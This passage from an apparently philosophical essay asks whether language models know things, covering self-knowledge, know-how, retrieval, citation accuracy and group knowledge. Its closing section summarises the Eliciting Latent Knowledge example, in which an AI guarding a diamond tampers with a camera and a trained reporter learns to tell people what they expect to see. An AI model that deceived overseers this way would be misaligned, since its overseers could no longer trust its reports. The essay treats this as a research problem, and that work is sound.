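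Even this advantage may overstate LLaMA's self-knowledge. Subtracting the outsider's score assumes that a small network can predict difficulty from a question as well as a large one could, but a larger outsider might do better.

Familiarity is another possible explanation, but an outsider cannot measure it, because a name may be familiar to one model and not to another. Lindsey and colleagues found features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to familiar names and suppress the model's default of declining to answer. These features become active when someone asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, and the model answers. If the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model declines to answer, but when the researchers activated the features artificially, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

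The same mistake can happen without interference if a model recognises a name but has not retained the fact it is asked about. That may be why GPT-4o gave a specific but wrong title when Kalai and colleagues asked it about Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, though nobody has traced the cause of that answer.

### A test that would separate familiarity from knowledge

Researchers could train two copies of a model on pages about an invented person. Her name would appear equally often and in the same kinds of article for both copies, but only the first copy's pages would include her birthday. The name would then be equally familiar to both copies, and the question "When was she born?" would seem equally difficult to an outsider. Researchers could ask each copy whether it knows the answer. If the first answers yes and the second answers no, their self-assessments depend on what they have retained.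 If both answer yes, they are relying on the name's familiarity.

A version that requires fewer resources uses one existing model and pairs of questions about the same person, one the model can answer and one it cannot. Researchers would have to balance the pairs for difficulty, because questions about dissertation titles are generally harder than questions about nationalities.

A model that failed this test could still sometimes know that it knows. Seo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people judge whether they know something partly by how much comes to mind and how easily. A reliabilist can accept such a cue wherever it is usually accurate. For example, a model's familiarity with Michael Jordan's name is a good sign that it can name his sport, but not that it can name his dentist.

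### Declining to answer

Current models can decline questions selectively. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon declined about 36% of the questions, and about 93% of its definite answers were right. If it had declined at random, it would also have scored about 93% by answering every question, but the most accurate model on the benchmark scored only 68%. Gemini therefore almost certainly declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

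This is useful to users, but it doesn't show how the model chose which questions to decline. A model that declined any question that looked obscure would also do fairly well. Refusals also depend on instructions. They almost disappeared on another benchmark when Epoch AI told models to guess.

Declining at the right time also requires less than knowing what one knows. Because AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a model with a probability q of being right can expect answering to be worth

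q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

points on average, and declining is worth none. The model should therefore answer whenever q is above one half. With a 60% chance of being right it should answer, although few people would say that it knows.

Some tests of whether models decline to answer do not depend on what the model knows. Seo and colleagues criticise SelfAware, a set of questions that models must sort into answerable and unanswerable. One of the unanswerable questions is "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The right response is the same however much a model knows about mountains, so the test measures reading comprehension.

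Keeling and Street discuss the worry that a model might be calibrated only because it copies how well-calibrated people write. Such a model would sound sure about capital cities and unsure about village mayors because careful writers do. Its confidence would be wrong where its gaps in knowledge differ from theirs, for instance on a well-known event that happened after its training ended.

### Whether models understand "know"

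Knowing that one knows requires a belief about one's own knowledge, so an accurate P(IK) score is not enough. A fuel gauge tracks how much petrol is in a car, but the car does not know that it is nearly empty. A model can have a belief about its own knowledge only if it has the concept of knowledge, and Das and Salow accept that KK fails for anyone who lacks that concept.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested how well 15 models handled words such as "know" and "believe", using 13,000 questions in 13 types of task. Some tasks tested whether models treat "know", unlike "believe", as implying that the claim is true. Others involved nested knowledge. For example, if James knows that Mary knows where the Koraku-en Garden is, then Mary knows where it is. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that the models did not firmly grasp that knowledge requires truth.

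The later journal version covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release about it, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) with GPT-4o and later models.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in checking false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
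| Drop in acknowledging "I believe that …" when the belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in accuracy on "Mary believes that …" when the belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had little trouble with Mary's false beliefs, so they could distinguish between what someone believes and what is true. They failed mainly when users described their own false beliefs. The models tended to correct the facts when they should have acknowledged the belief. This looks more like a habit from training than a missing concept, since assistants are usually supposed to correct users' mistakes.

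The habit still matters for self-assessment. A model asked whether it knows where the Koraku-en Garden is may reply "It's in Okayama", which gives the garden's location but doesn't show whether the model has any view about its own knowledge. All 24 models predate November 2025, so these results may understate how well the leading models of late 2026 handle such questions.

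## Knowing how and knowing that

A model that writes a working program or translates a letter into French can do something that takes a person years to learn. It is natural to say that the model knows how to program or translate, and someone could say this while doubting that it knows any facts. That position makes sense only if knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is the case.

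*Knowing How and Knowing That*, a lecture by Ryle (1945), gives the classic argument that the two differ. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and piece of tactical advice he can think of. The poor player memorises all of it and can recite it on demand, but he still plays badly, even though he isn't missing any truth that the clever player could tell him.

### Ryle's regress

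Ryle argued against "intellectualists", who hold that acting intelligently means first considering a truth about how to act and then applying it. His main objection is that a person can also consider a truth well or badly, for instance by thinking of the wrong advice. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of thinking, no intelligent act could begin. Hertzberg (2023) makes the same point about instruction manuals in *Acting Automatically*. Following a manual takes skill, and if every skill needed instructions, we would need a second manual on how to follow the first, and so on without end.

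Ryle adds an example that he takes from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises P of an argument but does not see that the conclusion C follows. The teacher gets him to accept a further truth, P → C. He accepts it and still doesn't draw the conclusion, so the teacher adds

(P and (P → C)) → C,

which doesn't help either. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference, and that no collection of extra truths can replace this ability.

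### The intellectualist reply

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their analysis. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way w such that

- Hannah knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle; and
- she thinks of w "under a practical mode of presentation".

The second condition excludes someone who watches a cyclist and correctly thinks "that is a way for me to ride", but would fall off at once if they tried. This person knows the right fact but doesn't think of it in the way that guides action.

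Stanley and Williamson avoid the regress by denying that people must consider a truth before they can act on it. Someone who opens a door uses the knowledge that turning the handle will open it, usually without thinking about it. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) also rejects the assumption that knowledge of facts is inherently contemplative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* reads Ryle as denying that intelligence needs special inner acts, which is different from denying that it involves mental states.

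The weak point of the reply is the practical mode of presentation, because it is hard to explain without mentioning the ability to ride. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes cannot solve the basic problem that a person could know that w is a way to swim and still not know how to swim.

### What the two views imply for models

On Ryle's view, a model could know how to program without knowing any truths about programming, but it would have to do more than produce working programs. Ryle distinguishes drill, which teaches a circus seal its tricks, from training, which teaches a recruit to read maps and to recognise and correct his own mistakes. A model that tests its program, finds the fault and repairs it is more like the recruit than the seal, unlike one that reproduces a memorised solution to a well-known exercise.

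If Stanley and Williamson are right, a model that knows how to translate also knows a fact, that a certain way of translating is a way for it to translate. It must therefore believe that fact and meet any other requirements for knowing it. On this view, people who doubt that models believe anything can say that models are able to do things, but not that they know how to do them. Stanley and Williamson accept this distinction between ability and knowing how. In their examples, Hannah digests food but does not know how to digest food, and a ski instructor knows how to perform a stunt that she cannot do herself.

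### Knowledge with a rationale

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) argues that neural networks have know-how but generally do not provide what it calls knowledge with a rationale. We find out whether a ten-year-old knows how to play chess by playing against her, and networks do well on comparable tests of translation, speech recognition and the board game Go. A network can have know-how even though nobody can read the rules off its weights. When AI researchers in the 1970s asked human experts for the rules behind their skills, the experts often couldn't state any.

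Knowledge with a rationale is knowledge that a wider theory explains and supports. Leibniz pointed out that the ancient Greeks and Romans had always seen day and night alternate within 24 hours. They would have been wrong to conclude that this happens everywhere, because it doesn't in the far north. More observations from the Mediterranean would not have revealed the exception, but astronomy explains both the rule and the exception. The paper argues that networks learn from examples as the ancients did, and that people cannot connect a network's result to a theory if they cannot understand how the network reached it.

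The paper qualifies its claim by noting that methods for explaining networks may improve and that people can learn something about a network from its training data. Emily Sullivan, whose work the paper discusses, gives the example of Deep Patient, a network that predicted many illnesses from medical records but did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that it relied partly on which tests doctors had ordered. Doctors screen for diabetes routinely, so the fact that they ordered a test reveals little about whether a patient has it.

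The argument applies better to Deep Patient than to a language model. The paper's example of someone who provides a rationale is a judge. A judge's brain is no easier to read than a neural network, but the judge provides a rationale by writing down reasons that an appeal court can examine. A language model can also write down reasons, and some of its mathematical proofs can be checked by computer. Its opacity is still a problem for anyone who wants to know whether those reasons are why it gave its answer.

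### Tacit knowledge

Some knowledge may guide what a system does without being written down anywhere in it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge of this kind, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if it looks up the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside it.

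Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- **Causal systematicity:** inputs that concern the same fact lead to their outputs through a shared internal cause.
- **Syntactic structure:** those inputs have a common property that brings the shared cause into play.

Suppose a network answers many differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. If it has memorised each question with its answer, it fails the second condition. If one internal structure produces all the answers, altering that structure should change them all without changing answers about the Brandenburg Gate.

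Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition, because they represent a word such as "coffee" slightly differently in each context. Budding weakens the condition, requiring only that inputs with similar meanings have similar representations. For the second condition, Budding relies on a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model. Changing one stored association, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, usually changed the answers to paraphrased prompts too and mostly left unrelated answers unchanged. After an edit placed the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that you pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

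Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated facts. Later work found that edits worked about as well outside the place where Meng and colleagues had located the fact, so it is unclear where the shared cause is.

The experiment also shows that tacit knowledge in this sense, unlike ordinary knowledge, can be false. After the edit, one internal structure produces the answer "Berlin" to many questions about the tower, so the model meets Davies's conditions just as well as before. But nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, because it isn't. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is a reason to attribute any stronger kind of knowledge to a model. Tacit knowledge does rule out the simplest sceptical view, that a model has only a long list of memorised phrases.

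### The claim that knowledge and behaviour are disconnected

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, grants that chatbots have knowledge in a loose sense, much as books do, but argues that they never use it to guide their behaviour. A chatbot can recite every rule of chess and then make an illegal move. Broersen thinks this happens because the chatbot recites the rules using patterns in texts about them but chooses its moves using patterns in records of games.

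Broersen argues that more training would hide the disconnect without removing it. In a thought experiment, a model is trained on chess books that all state the rules wrongly but contain only legal games. The model would play legally and state the wrong rules, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. Ordinary models seem consistent only because their training text was written by people who were mostly consistent.

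This shows that next-word training can produce a model whose statements and moves conflict, but not that the two are unconnected in every model. Broersen's own test for a connection is whether the behaviour would have been different if the knowledge had been. Researchers could apply it by telling a model that knights now move like bishops and watching how it plays. The edit to GPT-J was such a test, and it changed what the model wrote about a walk through the city.

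Broersen accepts that instructions in a prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour, but objects that they work only because the model has already learned patterns of obeying instructions. Ryle's regress suggests that this is true of everyone, since nobody can follow an instruction without already knowing how to follow instructions. Ryle also denied that skilled people normally act by consulting the rules they could state, so a chess player is not defective for moving without reciting the rules.

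The stronger part of Broersen's case concerns what happens after a mistake. People who notice that they have broken a rule they accept usually change what they do or say. Broersen reports that chatbots apologise and then repeat the mistake, and argues that they have no mechanism for restoring consistency. This claim is about how models behave as well as how they work, and it may not hold for newer models.

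### Stating a rule and failing to apply it

The best-known experiments on this gap are by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They begin with why exams work for people. Let f\*(x) be 1 if x is a correct use of a concept and 0 if it is not, and let f be someone's own understanding of it. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every way f in which people actually understand the concept,

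f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*.

For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will reveal the mistake when they define a haiku. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but misunderstands the concept. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they misjudged whether something was an example of the concept about 28% of the time, compared with the 50% error rate expected from guessing. They failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and just as often when asked to edit one. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed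 a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

The researchers did not give people the same tasks, so the claim that nobody who understood the concepts would fail in this way rests on selected examples. Ryle's poor chess player suggests that people can also state rules they cannot apply. In a second, more telling test, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it separately which it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, did so in only about 2%. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks, so its consistency did not make it good at applying the concepts.

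All seven models are now old. The gap is often smaller in newer work, but it has not disappeared. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) altered problems so that the usual method no longer applied. Across nine combinations of models and settings, models failed between 3% and 36% of the altered problems whose originals they had solved, with weaker models failing more. Some models correctly labelled a quantity as the average over a layer, but then used it in the calculation as if it were the value at the surface.

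*From Execution to Capability* (2026) reports a case much like Ryle's two chess players. It gave a larger and a smaller model the same written procedures for scientific problems. Only the larger model could make good use of the information in them. Its accuracy on problems held back for testing rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, while the smaller model benefited much less.

A model can sometimes apply a rule to short tasks but fail on long ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, whether all the numbers in a list were positive. Telling it to go through the list and answer "false" at the first counterexample helped with short and medium lists, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones. A person doing this in their head might also lose their place, and we would not conclude that they didn't know how to check a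 list.

In other failures, models don't act on their own reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested open models that reason at length, using puzzles based on the visual ones that websites use to keep out automated programs. The models' reasoning included at least one doubt about an initial wrong belief in 89.4% of attempts, but they gave up the belief in only 7.5%. One model calculated where a falling block would land, stated the result, and then submitted the square it had chosen earlier. Ryle admitted to a similar failure, lighting his pipe while agreeing with himself that he should smoke less.

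### Applying a rule without being able to state it

People can often do things they can't explain. Ryle thought that skill usually comes before any statement of its rules, as it does with grammar. A language model's arithmetic is a clear example. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done so, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is not the method they had traced inside the network.

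Both kinds of gap seem to occur in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which tested two small OpenAI models on games about competition between sellers. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in about 27% of 135 cases but carried it out in only one. GPT-5-mini described it about as often and carried it out in about 15% of cases. In one condition, GPT-5-mini's rates of right description and right action were both 25.9%, and the study concludes that the gap had closed. But it also reports a gap of 14.8% for that condition, apparently the share of cases with a right description and a wrong action. If so, an equal share must have had a right action and a wrong description, and some of those actions may have been lucky.

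Neither kind of gap settles the dispute between Ryle and the intellectualists. Ryle would say that a model that recites the rules of chess but breaks them lacks know-how. Stanley and Williamson can say that it knows the rules but does not think of them in the practical way that know-how requires. A model that adds correctly but misdescribes its method may still know, in that practical way, that its method works.

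### From skill to knowledge of facts

Skill can produce knowledge of facts. Stanley and Williamson's *Skill* (2017) gives the example of a wine-taster whose trained palate lets him know he has been served a Bordeaux. A model that is good at French might similarly come to know that a notice says the garden is closed on Mondays. But the wine-taster forms beliefs about wine, and his skill explains why they are true. A machine that identified Bordeaux by chemical analysis could be just as accurate, though few people would say it knew what it was analysing. Skill can make a belief well founded, but being skilled does not show that a model has beliefs. Yildirim and Paul's instrumental knowledge, which a model has because of its abilities, therefore still depends on whether the model has states that count as beliefs.

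Ryle thought that knowing a fact also requires skill in using it. Suppose someone can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley. When told how far Henley is from Nettlebed, a village on the way, they still cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle says this person has the fact as a museum has its exhibits, not as a workshop has its tools.

The same test works for a model that has written a program to sort names. Researchers can ask the model what the program will do with an empty list, or which names will end up in the wrong place if someone deletes the fourth line. A model that only reproduces familiar code will often get this wrong. One that reliably answers correctly is using information about this particular program, and its success is hard to explain as only an ability to write code. Those who think a model is only a tool can still say that it has the information without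 knowing anything.

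## Knowledge in systems that search and use tools

Many current models can search the web, read a company's documents or run a calculation before answering, much as a person can look up a fact they have forgotten. Suppose a user asks when the Koraku-en Garden opens in winter, and the model finds the time on a website. If the model's weights never held the opening time, it is not obvious whether the knower is the model, the model together with the website, the user, or all of them as a group.

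### How retrieval works

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe a system of this kind that they built and named Digital Andy. It answers questions about Clark's philosophy using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and a store of 58 of Clark's publications. It works in five steps:

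1. **Prepare the store.** A program cuts the publications into chunks, and a second model turns each chunk into a vector, here a list of 1,536 numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. **Query.** When a user asks a question, the program turns the question into a vector too.
3. **Fetch.** The program picks the chunks whose vectors are nearest to the question's.
4. **Add to the prompt.** The program puts these chunks into the prompt, with the question and an instruction to use them.
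5. **Generate.** The model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual.

If q is the question's vector and c is a chunk's, the system measures the distance between them as

d(q, c) = Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)².

If each text were represented by two numbers instead of 1,536, a question at (1, 2) would be at a squared distance of 1 from a chunk at (2, 2) and 25 from a chunk at (4, 6), so the program would rank the first chunk higher.

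Retrieval can fail even when the store contains the answer. Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when each chunk was a single paragraph. When the chunks were whole sections, the program fetched none that mentioned Lolo, and the system failed to recognise that Clark had a cat. A passing mention makes little difference to the vector of a long section.

In many systems, the model's final step is to cite a page for each claim. With live web search, a search engine replaces the document store, and the model often writes the queries itself and searches again after reading the results. With a calculator, the model writes the calculation in a set format, a program computes it, and the result goes into the prompt.

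### Where luck and error enter

Suppose the garden opens at 8:00 in winter and the model answers "8:00". The answer could still be right by luck, because the program may have fetched a page about a different garden, Koishikawa Korakuen in Tokyo, that happens to give the same time. If the Tokyo garden had opened at 9:00, the model would have answered "9:00".

The program may also fetch a page about the right garden that contains a mistake. If a travel site wrongly lists 9:00, a model that copies the time will give a wrong answer even though retrieval and generation both worked correctly. If the site's author guessed the time and happened to get it right, the model's answer is correct by luck, as a stopped clock sometimes is.

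Alternatively, the model may have learned the opening time in training, answered from memory and cited the garden's home page, which lists only the address. The model might then know when the garden opens, but the citation gives the user no reason to believe the answer.

### How often citations support claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often the pages that models cite support the models' claims. They gave research questions from a set of 130 to 14 models, which searched the web and wrote reports with citations. A program matched sentences to the pages cited for them and checked whether the links worked. Another language model judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers calibrated this judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

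| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links from the leading models nearly always lead to real pages, usually on the right subject, but that is little evidence that a page supports the claim it is cited for.

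When models were allowed to search more, the pages they cited supported fewer of their claims. The share for GPT-5.4 was 79% when it could use its tools at most twice, and 17% when it could use them up to 150 times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

An unsupported claim may still be true, because the judge also failed claims when the page didn't mention them or the evidence was unclear. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so it may have counted some that the citation wasn't meant to cover. The number of questions is also uncertain. The paper reports that one model produced usable reports for 83.3% of questions and another for 16.7%, which is possible with 30 questions but not with 130. Models released since then may do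 better.

According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on 100 PhD-level tasks ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, an AI search service, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The same paper reports that models made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. These results differ too much to give a general rate, but none is good enough for a user to treat a citation as proof without opening the page.

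### Otto's notebook

Whether a model and its documents can know something together depends on where a mind ends. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too.

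Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too, even before he opened the notebook, because the written address guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. They identify four features that make this plausible:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant;
- he can get at the information easily;
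- he automatically accepts what he finds there;
- he consciously accepted it in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

These are conditions for belief, and Otto knows the address only if his notebook is also accurate. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who wrote "51st Street" by mistake. His brain is the same as Otto's, but his belief is false. Similarly, if a model and its store can have beliefs together, someone could change those beliefs by editing a document, without changing the weights.

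### Pritchard's demand for integration

Pritchard (2018) holds in *Extended virtue epistemology* that a tool can contribute to a person's knowledge in this way only if it is integrated with their other abilities, so that they deserve credit for being right. One sign of integration is that information flows in both directions. For example, what you see can prompt a memory, and the memory can change where you look next. Another sign is that you respond to conflicts. If what you see conflicts with what you remember, you look again, discount one of them or wait for more evidence.

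Pritchard does not require people to have independent reasons for trusting the tool. He thinks that if someone relies on a phone only because she has checked its track record, she is using it as an instrument, and her knowledge rests on her own assessment of it.

| Resource | Notebook conditions | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed store that a program searches for the model | Mostly met, if the model accepts what it receives | Not met |
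| Fixed store that the model searches itself | Mostly met, if the model uses it whenever relevant | Met, if the model responds sensibly to conflicts |
| Live web search | Not met | Possible for the skill of searching, but not for the pages |
| Calculator that is always available | Access and trust met, but it stores no beliefs | Met, if the model checks results that look wrong |

The calculator is the clearest case of integration, but it extends the model's ability to do arithmetic. It contains no answer to 226 − 68 until someone enters the problem, so it cannot hold a standing belief as Otto's notebook does. Clark and Chalmers argue separately that outside resources can be part of thinking if they are reliably available when needed. A model meets both this condition and Pritchard's if it decides when to calculate, uses the result in its next step, and repeats the calculation when the result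 is implausible, such as a negative number of visitors to a garden.

Web search fails the notebook test mainly because of trust. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts, except for someone unusually skilled with it, reliant on it and trusting of it. Smart and Clowes note that accepting information automatically helps to make it part of one's mind, but responsible use of the Internet requires careful scrutiny. Clark, in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, finds a similar tension between being aware of a tool and having it as part of oneself. A model that compares a travel site with the garden's own page treats both as sources. It can still learn the opening time from them, just as people learn from books that are not part of their minds.

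### Whether the model has to start the search

Digital Andy fails the integration test because the model does not control retrieval. The surrounding program receives the question, searches the store, sends the prompt to the model and collects the answer. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem. Otto decides to open his notebook, while the model just receives what the program has chosen. They conclude that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, but according to a footnote, the three authors disagree about how much the problem matters, and the paper gives Smart's view.

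Starting the search seems less important than Smart suggests. People often remember things without trying, as when a smell brings back the name of a street, and they still know the name. Digital Andy more clearly lacks a way to react to a bad result. If the program fetches nothing about Lolo, the model cannot search again.

Smart and colleagues also consider whether the store is redundant, since GPT-3.5 could answer some questions about Clark's work without it when told to impersonate him. They argue that this doesn't matter as long as the fetched text affects the answer. Someone who could multiply two numbers mentally may still do it on paper, and the paper is then part of how they reach the result.

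Newer systems avoid both problems through active retrieval, in which a model answers from memory when it predicts it will answer well and searches otherwise. The method depends on how well the model can predict its own mistakes.

### Who knows the opening time

Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* distinguishes a language model on its own from a product that combines one with tools such as a search engine. The distinction matters here because the parts of such a product can differ in what they know.

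If the opening time is in a document but not in the weights, the model alone does not know it before the search. Once the text is in the prompt, the model is like someone who has just read the page, so it may know the time for the rest of the conversation. The model with a fixed store could know the time even before anyone asks, as Otto knows the museum's address, but only if the store is integrated with the model. Both claims assume that a model can know anything at all. Someone who thinks a model is only a tool will say that it is still only a tool when connected to a database.

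The user can know the time even if that is right. DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that people can treat a model as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but cannot justify a belief merely by taking the model's word for it as they would a friend's. A citation offers a way round this problem, because a user who opens the cited page and finds the winter hours is relying on the page, which the model helped them find.

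### Models as part of a person's mind

A user might rely on a model so much that it becomes their notebook. Smart and colleagues treat using outside tools as normal for both people and models. People use calculators because their brains are bad at long sums, and Smart and colleagues ask why a language model should not do the same. On this view, doing worse without tools is no objection to either people or models.

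*The extended hollowed mind* argues that generative AI is comparable to a calculator only when people use it to look something up or carry out a set procedure. A model can also weigh evidence and build an argument, and a student who lets it do so may never develop the ability. Hila similarly worries that if people across a society accept reliable answers without understanding the reasons for them, there will be fewer beliefs whose justification anyone can explain.

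These are reasons for caution about what people lose, but they do not show that the user lacks knowledge. A tourist who asks a model for the garden's opening time would gain little by working it out. The objection is stronger for a historian who asks which of two accounts of the garden's founding is right. The historian may come to know the answer from the model, but will not know how to defend it when a colleague disagrees.

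### Research that no single author could vouch for

People already depend on each other in this way. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors that reported how long certain subatomic particles last. Different people built the equipment, collected the data and did the analysis, and no single author had the expertise to vouch for all of it. If a person had to have all the evidence for a result in order to know it, none of the 99 would know the result they published.

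Hardwig saw two ways to avoid this conclusion. Either a person can know something by trusting others who have the evidence, or the group can know it even though no member does. On either view the paper can contain knowledge, but only if the physicists have good grounds for trusting each other. They can question a colleague's method, and a physicist who invents data risks their career.

Developers now divide work among AI agents in a similar way. Suppose one agent plans a report on Japanese gardens, ten others each look up a fact, and a last one writes it. The last agent has seen only the others' summaries. By Hardwig's reasoning, that alone does not prevent that agent or the team from knowing what the report states.

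The team still needs a member with good grounds for each part. If a search agent cites a page that does not support its claim, there may be no such member, and passing the claim on to other agents does not supply the missing evidence. Even at the 77% support rate of the best model in the study by Onweller and colleagues, ten independent claims would all have support only

0.77¹⁰ ≈ 7%

of the time. Agents that check each other's sources could raise this figure, but copies of the same model may also share the same mistakes.

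DuVall doubts that a model could belong to such a group. DuVall holds that a group can understand something collectively only if its members recognise that they depend on each other, and that models cannot recognise this. This is a claim about understanding, which may require more than knowledge. An agent that asks another to check a calculation at least behaves as if it recognises its dependence, so DuVall needs a reason to discount that behaviour.

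It is also harder to find out why a team of agents reached its conclusion. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) warns that people often cannot audit the most important steps of automated research, such as the choice of evidence. It proposes linking every key claim to the specific evidence for it, because a log of what the agents did would not show how the evidence bears on the claim.

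## Why alignment research speaks of what models know

A user can check a model's answer about a garden's opening time on the garden's website. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about answers that are hard to check because the model has information that people lack, or a reason to hide information. They often describe their aim as finding out what a model knows. They use "know" in several senses, most of which require less than epistemologists require for knowledge.

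### Facts as database entries

One of these senses comes from databases. A knowledge base is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) devised their fill-in-the-blank test of what a model knows so that they could compare language models with knowledge bases.

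The test has no separate condition for belief or justification. It includes truth only because the researchers took the facts from trusted sources. On their largest set of facts, the bigger version of BERT ranked the right word first about 32% of the time and in its top ten about 60% of the time. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it gave Rome a slightly higher probability than Florence, the right answer. A database would have returned the stored city or nothing, so comparing BERT to one doesn't help us decide whether BERT half-knew the answer.

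Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound, since another wording might have produced more right answers. They also warned that BERT might answer correctly only because it had learned which names occur together, without understanding the sentences.

### The diamond in the vault

Petroni and colleagues could check every answer, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where nobody can. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos may look good only because the actions include tampering with the camera.

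Christiano and colleagues write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, with the verb in quotation marks. They argue that it could not otherwise have predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the real room. This is a good argument about tampering but a weaker one about a perfect fake diamond. The video looks the same whether the diamond on the pedestal is real or fake, so predicting it correctly does not show that the predictor can tell the difference.

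To get at this information, developers could train a reporter, an added part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply reliable answers only for simple scenes, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- a direct translator, which converts the predictor's own picture of events into an answer;
- a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would say.

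If the system fools the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Training on simple scenes is not guaranteed to produce the translator. If people mislabel some scenes, training even favours the simulator, because the simulator copies their mistakes.

Even a perfect translator would report only what the predictor represents. If the predictor wrongly inferred that the diamond was safe, the report would be false, so "latent belief" would be a more exact name for what the translator reveals. The Alignment Research Center, which introduced the example, later described the problem without the word "knowledge". Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the problem as distinguishing cases where a model predicts that the diamond will "actually" stay from cases where it predicts that the diamond will merely appear to. Others use "belief" and "knowledge" interchangeably.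 EleutherAI's introduction to the problem, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, refers to models' "beliefs" and to what systems "know" in the same sentence.

### Searching for truth inside a network

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) also write of "beliefs" or "knowledge" without choosing between them. They wanted to find a model's view of a question without using labelled answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

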